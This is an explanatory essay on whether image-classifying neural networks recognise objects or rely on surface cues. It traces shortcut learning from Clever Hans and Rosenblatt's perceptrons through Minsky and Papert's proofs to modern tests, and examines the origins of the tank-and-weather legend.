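# Did neural networks trained on images learn to recognise objects, or only surface cues?

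## What does it mean to ask whether a network understands an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights, that come from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers have built such networks since the perceptron of 1958, and many have scored well on tests. Critics have long suspected that the scores came from cues that are easier to pick up than the objects themselves, such as the brightness of the picture, the background, the texture of a surface or, in recent systems, the wording of a question. In a much-repeated story, a network that was meant to find tanks in photographs sorted the photographs by the weather instead. Both sides of the dispute usually accept the scores but disagree about what produced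 them.

### Training and testing

A network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. To train it, a developer collects photographs, people label each one, and the developer randomly splits the collection in two. The network trains on one part. Its weights start at random values, so its first answers are arbitrary. For each photograph, a formula called the loss function measures the gap between the network's answer and the human label as a single number, and a procedure called the optimiser shifts the weights slightly to reduce that number. After many repetitions, the answers mostly match the labels. The training procedure includes no definition of a cow, so the network can learn to use any pattern in the grid that lowers the loss.

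The other part of the collection is the held-out test set, which contains examples kept back from training, normally from the same source. It can expose a network that has merely memorised its training photographs, but not one that has learned a quirk of the whole collection, because the random draw puts the quirk into both parts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test parts held similar mixes of writers. The shuffle discarded the record of what changes from one writer to the next, which would show whether a regularity is stable.

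An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. A test set holds 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand. For the camels, these numbers are reversed. One network has learned to label an animal a cow if the background is green and a camel if it is beige. Another has learned to use the animal's shape, which gives the right answer nine times in ten on either background.

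| Test photographs | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, as collected | 95% | 90% |
| Only the 50 with an unusual background | 0% | 90% |
| All 1,000, with every background swapped | 5% | 90% |

Anyone who ranks the two networks by their ordinary test scores will pick the wrong one. The 50 photographs with odd backgrounds show the problem, but they have little effect on an average over 1,000. If the collection had contained no odd backgrounds and the shape rule had been perfect, the two rules would have given the same answer on every photograph, and no number of further photographs from that source could have distinguished them.

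Training has the same weakness. Suppose one network can detect both the grass and the shape, each as a yes or no. The two cues disagree on about 140 of the 1,000 photographs. The background is right on 95 of those and the shape on 45. A network trained only to reduce its errors makes the fewest by following the background whenever the cues disagree, so its shape detector makes no difference to its answers.

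The grass is a surface cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the data but does not make it right. The background rule is a shortcut, a decision rule built on surface cues that works on the usual test but fails when the cues change. The swap is an extreme distribution shift, a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it later receives. Networks trained with the same recipe may not all learn the same shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes recipes that can yield many different networks with equal scores on held-out data. Arbitrary choices during training determine which one the developer gets, and the differences may only show up in a new setting.

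Arjovsky and colleagues presented the field's stock example, cows and camels, explicitly as a thought experiment, but it is easily mistaken for a real one. A year later, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) credited Beery, Van Horn and Perona with training a network on cows and camels and seeing it fail on beaches. Their cow example, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), was in fact three photographs of cows with labels from a commercial service, ClarifAI. The service was 99% confident that the photograph taken in a pasture showed a cow, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for the two taken by the sea.

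Beery and colleagues used pictures of wild animals from 20 fixed, automatic cameras in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on ten of the sites. It misidentified 19% of the animals in new pictures from those sites and 41% in pictures from nine unfamiliar sites. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the rate still more than doubled at unfamiliar sites with most of the scenery gone. Background alone may therefore not explain the gap, and lighting and camera angle also differ from site to site. A classifier that still gets 59% right across 15 kinds of animal at unfamiliar sites is nothing like the pure background rule of the invented case. Real networks tend to mix object recognition with reliance on surface cues, which is much of why the dispute has lasted.

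That network dates from 2018, but researchers still use the swap. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies it to vision-language-action models, which control a robot based on camera images and a verbal instruction. In training, task A is always paired with visual cue A and task B with cue B. The test swaps the cues, so task A comes with cue B and task B with cue A. The "shortcut rate" is the share of test trials in which the robot attempts the task suggested by the irrelevant cue instead of the one it was told to do.

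### Which rules count as shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, set out the classification of decision rules that much of the later literature uses. Their illustration was a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, it dropped to guessing, because it had learned the positions. The classification narrows step by step:

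- All possible rules, including useless ones. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails at once, since the moons have white pixels too.
- Rules that solve the training images. Some of these solve nothing else, which is known as overfitting.
- Rules that also solve a held-out test set from the same source. For stars and moons there are at least three: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
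- The intended rule, which goes on working when the images differ systematically from the training images. Here that is shape.

Under this scheme, a shortcut solves the held-out test but fails on the systematically different images. The shortcuts a network can learn depend partly on its architecture. The stars-and-moons network had separate weights for every position in the image. A convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same small learned filters across the whole image.

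The scheme depends on what is "intended", and Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. Nothing in the training images indicated that the network's makers wanted it to use shape. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to see why researchers object to certain cues. A paper could raise more than one objection. In 44% of papers the objection was that the cue would not carry over to new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that relying on it could do harm, and in 18% that a person would not use it. Only 4% used the statistician's definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not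 causal.

### Clever Hans

The standard comparison here is Clever Hans, a horse that belonged to a Mr von Osten in Berlin and answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, is named after him. Hans also answered strangers when his owner was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched him and reported that they had found no tricks.

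The psychologist Carl Stumpf and his co-workers then ran controlled tests, which Pfungst (1911) describes in *Clever Hans*. Oskar Pfungst, who conducted them, saw that whenever Hans answered correctly in an ordinary performance, the questioner also knew the answer. To separate the two, he showed Hans cards with numerals, sometimes letting the questioner see the card and sometimes hiding it from everyone but Hans. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the answer and in 8% of 49 when the questioner didn't. For addition, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men shared their numbers, he got 29 of 31. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so the difference could not be due to the horse being tired or unsettled.

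Next he looked for the cue. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 6% of the tests in which he could not see the questioner and 89% of those in which he could. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how a control that only partly removes a cue can hide reliance on it. In 39 of those 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen round the edge, and he was right in 72% of these doubtful cases. Anybody who counted them as "not seen" would have found Hans right about half the time without seeing the questioner, and would have wrongly concluded that he did not need to see.

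The cue was the questioner's posture. When the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up by a tiny amount, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until 20, and got 20. Producing a chosen wrong answer by controlling the cue is stronger evidence of reliance on that cue than failure alone, because an animal or a network can fail an unfamiliar test for many reasons.

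Geirhos and colleagues drew on this tradition in animal psychology for a working rule that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who claim the higher ability, but it does not show that networks lack such abilities, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge.

### Three things "understanding" has meant

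People who ask whether a network understands an image have meant at least three different things, and much of the argument comes from switching between them.

Understanding an image can mean that the network keeps giving correct answers under distribution shift. Researchers test this by scoring it on changed images, such as ones with swapped backgrounds, photographs from new camera sites, or drawings in place of photographs. The difficulty is choosing which changes to test. Bell and Wang point out that no rule can hold under every possible shift, because any correlation fails in some conceivable collection of images, and that researchers rarely specify which shifts they mean. The shape rule in the invented case held after one swap, but it might still depend on some other cue that nobody thought to change.

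The question can also mean whether some of the network's internal features correspond to objects or their parts. Scores alone can't settle this, so researchers record what units respond to and alter them to see whether the network's answer changes. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) compared training on skewed data with training on clean data, layer by layer, and found no single place where the shortcut was located. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading cue, and the late layers mostly by losing the feature that mattered. An object feature found at one depth may therefore have no effect on the final answer. The network that detects shape but always answers according to the grass would pass this second kind of test, but would score 5% when the backgrounds changed.

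The last meaning is that the network makes the same mistakes as people. To test this, researchers show both the same images and compare their errors. Geirhos and colleagues describe abstract patterns that networks of that period labelled "guitar" with high certainty, although many images that could get this label look nothing like guitars to a person. A network can do well on shifted images and badly on this test. For example, the shape rule's errors might all be on cows photographed from behind, which any child could name. It would still be 90% accurate on every background, but no person would make those errors. A network could also match people's errors on ordinary photographs, then lose much of its accuracy when the backgrounds change.

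It is debatable how much it matters whether a network makes errors like those people make. Bell and Wang cite evidence that some findings about visual perception differ between societies, so there may be no single human standard to match. In medicine, the aim may be to do better than people. There is also a separate dispute over whether people and networks face equal tests.

### Is a reliable cue real knowledge?

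A serious objection to calling such cues shortcuts is that they can reflect real facts about the world. Cows stand on grass more often than camels do, and it seems odd to call it cheating when a network learns this. People also use context. They recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, though removing those surroundings impairs recognition much less in people than in networks.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They altered training photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice, but enough that a standard network misclassified each one. They then relabelled each photograph with the class the network had assigned, so the labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained on these photographs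 still did well on unaltered test photographs. The invisible patterns it had relied on were therefore real regularities in the pictures, not accidents of the training sample.

A cue can also be useful without being a cause. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, so a forecaster could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night, even though neither causes the other.

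The objection is right about the cue, but only within limits. In the invented case, the background rule's score is the share of animals on their usual background, so it scores higher than the shape rule when that share is above 90% and lower when it is below. The network has learned where photographers found the animals, and a user who will only ever sort photographs from that source should prefer the background rule. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly define a spurious correlation as one that nobody expects to hold in future as it held in the past. Their remedy is to keep the sources separate instead of shuffling them together. If 80% of cows stand in green pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between cows and green varies, and training can be made to discount it.

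"Cheating" is therefore the wrong word, since the network broke no rule that anyone had given it. But a high score still does not show that the network recognises cows, because that would include recognising cows on beaches. Hans could not add, although he too had real knowledge and noticed head movements that a professional circus manager had missed.

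## What did the first perceptrons recognise, and what was claimed for them?

The dispute over what networks recognise began with the perceptron, a network that adds up weighted evidence from simple detectors and compares the sum with a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed it as a model of how a brain could learn to perceive. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research began funding the work in July 1957. A year later a newspaper reported that the machine would be conscious, although it existed only as a simulation on a Weather Bureau computer.

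### The July 1958 demonstration

Rosenblatt first showed the perceptron to the public in Washington on 7 July 1958, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. Reporters saw it simulated on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. The *New York Times* described the test the next day under the headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". The computer received two cards, one with squares marked on the left and the other on the right. It did not distinguish between them for the first fifty trials, but after that it gave a different answer for each side.

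This task did not require recognising shapes. Both cards carried squares, so a program could have passed by comparing the number of marks in the left and right halves. Position was the whole task here, whereas it was a shortcut for the network that sorted stars and moons by their place in the picture. The task was a fair first test of a learning rule, since nobody had programmed the distinction, but it gave no evidence about whether the machine could recognise objects.

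The newspaper's first sentence said that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Further down, the report attributed the last two abilities to Rosenblatt, and only as possible in principle. Neither appears in the accounts that the Navy and Rosenblatt printed that summer. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) credited Rosenblatt with proving the concept of a machine that recognises its surroundings "without any human training or control". It said the machine itself was about a year from completion, and listed clouds, trees and people among the things the machine might eventually tell apart.

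Much of the newsletter's wording matches an article that Rosenblatt (1958) wrote for his laboratory's magazine. The article describes two kinds of perceptron. In one, an experimenter forces the right response to each training figure. Rosenblatt predicted that a version with 100 detectors for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time on figures it had already seen and 85% on new ones. With unlimited training, both rates would approach 89%. Without an experimenter, this kind of perceptron ended up giving the same response to everything.

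Rosenblatt's claim about learning without training concerned a different kind of perceptron, in which the strength of each detector decays over time. He had a theorem about this kind, but a program to simulate it was still running. The boldest claim in both printed accounts therefore rested on the theorem, while the simulations he reported as complete were of the kind that needed a teacher. The newsletter obscured this difference by crediting the simulated system "in each case" with teaching itself.

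Rosenblatt also wrote that a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and obey spoken commands, and he imagined one as a robot passenger on a spacecraft. He added that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that practical applications should not be expected soon. The newspaper left out this caution, but Rosenblatt had encouraged some of the excitement with his article's subtitle, which promised a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind".

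Later retellings date the hardware too early. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* (2026) links a *Times* headline of 13 July 1958 to the room-sized Mark I, which the Navy that month still described as a year away.

### How the Mark I worked

The laboratory demonstrated the finished Mark I to the press on 23 June 1960 (*Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*). According to the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960), its camera held 400 photocells in a 20 by 20 grid where the film would normally go. Each cell was either on or off, so the machine received only a coarse silhouette.

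The camera was connected to 512 detectors, or "association units". Each was wired to a small number of photocells at random positions on the grid. At most 15 of these cells counted towards switching the detector on when lit, and at most 15 others counted against it. The detector switched on when the lit cells counting for it outnumbered those counting against it by a set margin. This wiring stayed fixed during training.

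Every active detector sent a voltage, called its weight, to a response unit, which switched on if the total passed its threshold. A small electric motor set each weight by turning a dial, and the positions of the 512 dials made up the machine's memory.

The most effective training method was error correction. The operator showed the machine a figure and made a change only if the response was wrong. Closing a switch then made motors turn the dials that set the active detectors' weights until the response flipped. Suppose three detectors are active with weights of 3, 2 and −1, the threshold is 0, and the response should be off. The total is 4, so the response is on. Lowering each weight by 1.5 brings the total to −0.5 and switches the response off. Part of this correction also applies to any new figure that activates some of the same detectors. Rosenblatt expected generalisation to come from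 this overlap, because a new square should share more active detectors with other squares than with circles.

Hay and colleagues knew that the machine might sort figures by something other than shape. They list position, form, size and frequency of occurrence among the properties it could use, and say that training can generally make it use the one the experimenter wants. That is only partly true, because the labels do not distinguish shape from size if every large figure in the training set is also a square.

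They also describe a device that set the response units automatically during long experiments. Each slide had a small hole punched at its top edge, and the position of the hole encoded the correct response. Light through the hole fell on the top row of photocells, which set the response units. The operator had to unplug that row from the detectors and connect it to a separate circuit, so the network never received the spot of light. Otherwise the network could have learned the position of the hole and ignored the figure.

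### Letters, shapes and ships

Albert Murray, an engineer at the same laboratory, tested whether the Mark I could help people search aerial photographs (*Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, 1961). He first trained the machine to respond to the letter X, then showed it X and nine other letters ten times each, always upright but in different positions.

| Letter shown | Times the machine responded "X", out of 10 |
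|---|---|
| X | 10 |
| E, O | 10 each |
| R, U | 8 each |
| S | 7 |
| A, N, T | 3 each |
| K | 1 |

The machine detected every X, but it also gave the "X" response to 59% of the other letters. It accepted O as an X every time and almost always rejected K, even though K, like X, has diagonal strokes that meet. The machine was not relying on the crossing of two strokes, and Murray's table does not show what it relied on instead.

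The machine did better with simpler shapes. When the target was an X and the alternatives were a circle, a square, a triangle, a hatchwork of lines and a field of dots, it detected all 78 Xs and gave false alarms on 17% of the rest. When Murray made the circle the target, the machine detected all 79 circles but also accepted 17 of 24 squares. A circle and a square look much alike on the grid of photocells, so this error at least resembles one a person might make.

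Murray explained the errors of the X-trained machine in a similar way, writing that it had most trouble with the hatchwork, which contains many accidental Xs. His own counts do not support this plausible explanation. The machine responded to 10 of 49 hatchwork images (20%), but to 7 of 24 squares and 7 of 24 triangles (29% each). The hatchwork produced the most false alarms because Murray had shown it about twice as often as either shape.

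He found two ways to reduce false alarms. One was to show each figure in four positions and combine the four responses, which cut false alarms from 27% to 3% for a machine trained on X. The other was to train the machine on some non-targets as well. With both methods, a machine trained on X made no false alarms in 30 tests, but one trained on circles still accepted half the squares and half the triangles.

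The machine could not use aerial photographs, because without greys they became a jumble of black spots. Murray instead traced objects from photographs and filled in the outlines. After training on a ship, the machine detected it in 20 of 24 tests against a cluttered background and responded to the clutter alone in 3 of 24.

His best control used an aircraft parked inside a revetment, a protective earthwork. The machine responded to the combination in 11 of 12 tests, to the aircraft alone in 2 of 12 and to the empty revetment in none, so it was not relying on either part alone. It may still have relied on the amount of black, since the combination has more black than either part. The machine always rejected a set of sheds and trenches, but this would rule out that explanation only if the set was about as black as the target. Kanal and Randall's tank detector, a few years later, also used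 aerial photographs.

The background could also make the machine fail. It recognised a regular grid of dots, like a tank farm seen from the air, in all 20 tests on a plain background and all 20 with light clutter, but in only 20% of tests with the hatchwork behind the dots.

Film from the mid-1960s shows a researcher training a perceptron to tell men from women in photographs of faces. According to Smithsonian magazine, the perceptron classified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his shaggy hair. Hair is the obvious explanation, but one error isn't enough to confirm it without also testing the perceptron on the same face with short hair.

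In *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, Uhr and Vossler judged that randomly wired machines had "relatively poor identification ability", with the possible exception of a modified perceptron by Roberts. Uhr and Vossler were building a different kind of recognition program at the time.

### The first shared test

It was hard to say how poor, because each laboratory tested its machine on its own images. The first widely shared collection of images came from Bill Highleyman, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had 50 people print the letters and digits by hand. He recorded each character as a 12 by 12 grid of black and white points. *‘Highleyman’s AI’ directory* lists later work on his data along with his 1961 doctoral thesis on linear decision functions, which are weighted sums of the kind a perceptron computes.

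Nagy (2010), in *Document Systems Analysis*, counts more than 50 requests for the collection by August 1967 and calls it the most often used data set ever. It also started arguments about whether the test was fair. Bledsoe (1961), whose rival method looked up combinations of a few image points, objected that it was too early to judge how well his method would read such varied characters.

Munson, Duda and Hart reported in *Experiments with Highleyman's Data* (1968) that general statistical methods had misread between 42% and 60% of the characters. Random guessing among 36 characters would misread 97%, so these methods had learned something about the characters, but too little to read them reliably. Munson and his co-authors reduced the error to 32% by detecting edges and then classifying the result. The improvement came from people choosing a better description of the image, which a perceptron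 with random wiring was supposed to make unnecessary.

They also estimated the lowest error rate that people could reach on the same images, and proposed it as the standard. This was a sensible correction, because some of the characters were illegible at that resolution, and failing to read an illegible character is not evidence that a machine uses the wrong cue.

In separate work, Munson (1968) built larger files of known quality. According to Nagy's summary, one contained 6,762 characters by 49 writers, on a finer grid of 24 by 24. The characters came from the alphabet of the programming language FORTRAN, and Munson used the surrounding program text to correct misread characters. A system that does this can score well on a page while reading individual characters badly. Later researchers still shared test data but looked much less closely at what contributed to a score.

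### Why local evidence cannot show that a figure is connected

These results left open whether a bigger perceptron with more training would do better. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians at MIT, showed in *Perceptrons* (1969) that for some properties it would not. Rosenblatt (1961) had already recommended one of Minsky's articles in the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, as the view of "the loyal opposition".

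One such property is whether a figure is connected, that is, all in one piece. The proof concerns perceptrons whose detectors each cover only a limited patch of the image, and it needs only four figures. Each figure has three long parallel bars, one above another. At each end, a short upright stroke joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece, like a squared-off S, if the two strokes join different pairs of bars, but if they join the same pair, the third bar is separate.

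The bars must be longer than the widest patch, so that no detector covers both ends. The sums in the table are invented, and the threshold is 10.

| Figure | Left stroke joins | Right stroke joins | In one piece? | Perceptron's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | top and middle | top and middle | no | 8 |
| B | middle and bottom | top and middle | yes | 11 |
| C | top and middle | middle and bottom | yes | 12 |
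| D | middle and bottom | middle and bottom | no | 15 |

A is disconnected, so its sum must not exceed the threshold. Moving the left stroke turns A into B, which is connected, so the sum must now exceed the threshold. Only the detectors near the left end are affected, and in this example they add 3. Moving the right stroke instead turns A into C, which is also connected, so the detectors near the right end must also push the sum over the threshold. They add 4. Moving both strokes turns A into D. The detectors on the left are unaffected by the change on the right, so they add 3 again, and those on the right again add 4. The sum is now 15, well over the threshold, so the perceptron classes D as connected, although it is disconnected.

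Different weights do not help. Because each end contributes separately, the sums for A and D always add up to the same total as the sums for B and C. A correct perceptron would need the sums for B and C to be above the threshold and the sums for A and D to be at or below it, which would make the total for B and C larger. No weights can meet these conditions, so training cannot produce a correct perceptron.

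A limited test could miss this failure. If a collection contained only figures like A and B, a perceptron could score 100% on a held-out test set by checking only the left end, but it would be wrong on every C and every D.

### Which networks the proof covers

The argument applies to any network that scores patches of an image separately, adds the scores and compares the sum with a threshold, no matter how many detectors it has or how complex each one's calculation is within its patch. It also applies to modern networks that add up separate scores for small patches.

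Minsky and Papert's theorem about detectors whose points lie close together does not strictly apply to the Mark I, because its detectors were wired to photocells all over the grid. Their second theorem limits the number of points each detector can use instead of their spread. It shows that no fixed number of points per detector is enough to judge connectedness once the image is large enough. A Mark I detector used at most 30 of the 400 photocells, but the theorem does not settle what 30 points can do on a 20 by 20 grid, because it concerns ever larger images.

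Neither theorem covers networks with further layers between the detectors and the response. In the example with the bars, one unit could register that the left stroke joins the lower pair and another that the right stroke does. An extra layer can then switch the response on when exactly one of these is true, which gives the correct answer for all four figures. Deep convolutional networks have many layers, and units in their later layers can draw on the whole image. In 1969 researchers had no widely used method for training the extra layers. Minsky and Papert judged intuitively, without a proof, that extending the perceptron to more layers would be sterile. Backpropagation, a method for adjusting the weights in every layer, spread in the 1980s and proved that judgement wrong.

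A failure on connectedness is also weak evidence that a network sees less than people do. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two spiral patterns, only one of which is connected, and most people can't tell which at a glance and have to trace the line. An ordinary computer program can do the same with very little memory, so the limit applies to judging the whole figure in one step by adding up its parts.

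### Did the book end the first wave of research?

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the usual story that the proofs halted research on neural networks for more than a decade. He agrees that people took the proofs to mean that further progress was impossible and that the approach had to be abandoned. But he attributes that reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules instead of training networks and was then gaining money and institutional authority. Researchers in the area interpreted the same proofs differently, and they rewrote the history after networks revived in the late 1980s.

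His account fits the mathematics, since the theorems do not support the conclusion that people drew from them. The book may still have had an effect, particularly as Minsky and Papert had themselves expressed a low opinion of multilayer networks. Papert acknowledged that he was an interested party. His 1988 essay *One AI or Many* described the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which he had been given a part.

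### Later tests of symmetry, counting and sameness

The proofs don't apply to deep networks, so suitable weights may exist, but only experiments can show whether training finds them. In *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?*, Yan and Zhou (2017) took a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it to tell symmetric patterns from asymmetric ones. They then made test images by removing part of one half of each symmetric training pattern and mirroring one half of each asymmetric one. Each test image therefore resembled a training image with the opposite label, which would mislead a network that had learned only the general appearance of the examples.

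They added the altered images to the training set, retrained the network, and tested it on new alterations. A final round used patterns unlike any in training. People usually worked out the rule from a few examples and then made only careless mistakes. The network needed orders of magnitude more examples and still made obvious errors, especially on the altered and unfamiliar images. Counting up to three was easier for it than symmetry, and it scored close to 100% on one test with shapes that were not in its training set. The comparison of learning speed is not quite fair, because the people already knew what symmetry was and only had to guess that it was the rule.

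For a while, judging whether two shapes are the same looked like a harder limit. Kim, Ricci and Serre reported in *Not-So-CLEVR* (2018) that convolutional networks struggled to learn this task as the images became more varied, though they easily learned whether two shapes were side by side or one above the other. Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained a deeper network that mastered the task on one style of image but often failed on others, which suggests it had learned something about the style.

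In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini and colleagues found that some networks first trained on very large image collections reached nearly perfect accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. Training on shapes without colour or texture worked best, presumably because it left fewer surface cues to learn. The earlier failures were therefore due to the particular networks and training sets used, not to a limit of deep networks in general.

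Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have also had trouble counting. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo and colleagues tested that year's leading models on pictures of familiar things with one element added, such as an animal with an extra leg or a three-stripe logo with a fourth stripe. On average, the models counted correctly about 17% of the time. They tended to give the usual number for the animal or logo, so recognising the object led them to the wrong count.

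## Did an early network learn to tell sunny from cloudy photographs instead of finding tanks?

The best-known story of a perceptron's failure may be untrue. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find tanks in photographs, but the network sorted the photographs by the weather instead. Nobody has found a report of this experiment, the names of the researchers or a first-hand account of the failure. The only surviving evidence is of a real project on tanks in aerial photographs, which its leader remembered as a success, and one man's memory of suggesting at a meeting that a tank detector was only measuring brightness.

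### The story and its versions

*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) contains the earliest full version of the story that anyone has traced. Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades, wrote the article with his brother Stuart. In their telling, the army photographed a wood without tanks and then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The network learned to separate the two sets, and it also correctly sorted pictures from each set that it had not trained on. The researchers then took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely. Eventually someone noticed that the tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and the empty wood on a cloudy one, and that the network had learned to detect shadows.

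The first test was an ordinary held-out test. Its pictures came from the same two days as the training pictures, so it could not reveal that the network was telling sunny from cloudy photographs instead of finding tanks.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus called the story a "legend" and cited no source. Hubert Dreyfus also told it in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, published the same year, in almost the same words but without calling it a legend, as Jeff Kaufman (2015) noticed in *Detecting Tanks*. The 1972 edition of the book does not contain the story. Dreyfus seems to have told it in a BBC series in 1991, and one person remembers hearing it in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

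These dates come from Gwern Branwen, who collected about two dozen versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The table lists the Dreyfus version and five others, from Neil Fraser (1998), a computing lecture at Rice University (2002), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2006), Marvin Minsky (2011) and Blay Whitby, the author of a beginner's guide to AI (2012).

| Version | Period | What the network had to separate | What it used | How the mistake came out |
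|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | Early perceptrons | A wood with and without tanks | Shadows | The researchers took more pictures |
| Fraser | 1980s | Trees with and without hidden tanks | Colour of the sky | The Pentagon ordered new pictures |
| Rice lecture | 1991 Gulf War | Friendly and enemy tanks | Clear publicity shots against blurred spy photographs | Robot tanks fired at everything or nothing |
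| Hayles | Not given | Real tanks and plywood ones | Clouds | A test put both in one landscape |
| Minsky | Not given | A forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Darkness of the film | Someone found that the two rolls had been developed differently |
| Whitby | Not given | A firing range with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | The network "found" a tank that was entirely behind a dune |

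Even the weather differs between versions of the story. The tanks are in sunshine in Dreyfus and Dreyfus's version and under cloud in Fraser's. In a few versions, the network fails on the first new pictures it receives, which would suggest that it had memorised its training pictures rather than relied on the weather.

The contradictions prove that people changed the story as they passed it on, but they could have done that to a true story too. The lack of a source is a better reason for doubt. Kaufman adds that the story lets its audience feel cleverer than the experts, and that none of the many people who would have worked on such a project has come forward to correct the record. Their silence is weaker evidence if the Army kept the work secret, as it did in one case.

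### The tank detector at Philco

In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked at Philco, an electronics company in Pennsylvania, on detecting tanks. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) described a two-level procedure for finding complex targets in aerial photographs. At the first level, separate functions each produced a partial decision from features in a small area of the picture. The second level combined these decisions.

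Kanal recalled the project in his foreword to *Artificial Neural Networks and Statistical Pattern Recognition* (1991). The units worked like those of a perceptron, but the team calculated their weights statistically from sample pictures instead of correcting one error after another. In an award lecture, *On pattern, categories, and alternate realities* (1993), Kanal explained that he had turned away from perceptron training by 1962, partly because nobody had a well-defined method for networks with several layers.

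The Philco system is therefore an imperfect match for a story about a network that learned from its mistakes. It could still have sorted the pictures by weather, however. If all the tank pictures in a sample are brighter than the rest, a statistical calculation will pick up the difference as readily as training does.

According to Kanal, the method worked well enough in practice that the Army agency funding the previously unclassified project decided to classify its final reports. The agency's promised funding then went to a group working on optical filtering. Kanal mentions no failure. He was judging his own work almost thirty years later, and the agency may have had other reasons for classifying the reports. But his is the only account by someone who worked on a tank detector in those years, and it contradicts the story.

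### A question from the audience

The detail about sunny and cloudy days most likely comes from a remark by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist whose company in Los Angeles worked on computer vision in the early 1960s. In 2013 he wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had retold the story, to say that it came from him. About fifty years earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, Fredkin had heard a talk on a "random net" that could detect tanks in a picture of a field. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but did not claim that anyone had checked.

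Branwen combines the two recollections into a history in which Kanal and Randall, or a colleague, gave the talk. Nobody could answer Fredkin on the spot, and someone in the audience later repeated his suggestion as a finding. The Army's secrecy kept the Philco team from correcting the rumour. Later tellers needed an ending, so they made up various ways for the researchers to discover their mistake, until Dreyfus fixed one version in print.

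Parts of this account have support. Fredkin remembers asking the question, Kanal remembers the secrecy, and the printed versions gained details over time. It is conjecture that Fredkin was listening to a talk about the Philco work, that his question went unanswered, that a listener retold it as fact, and that the story reached Dreyfus by word of mouth.

The link to Philco is the least secure. "Random net" would naturally describe a perceptron with random wiring, like the Mark I, but not Philco's calculated detectors, although Fredkin may have used the term loosely after half a century. There were other candidates. SRI's *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* describes a small machine, with an 8 by 8 grid as its image sensor, that would begin with perceptron-type logic as part of a study of aerial photographs. Branwen argues that a rival tank project would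 have left reports that the government has since declassified. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, which the CIA has released, seems to be one such report. It lists "tanks-versus-background experiments" with an adaptive learning program.

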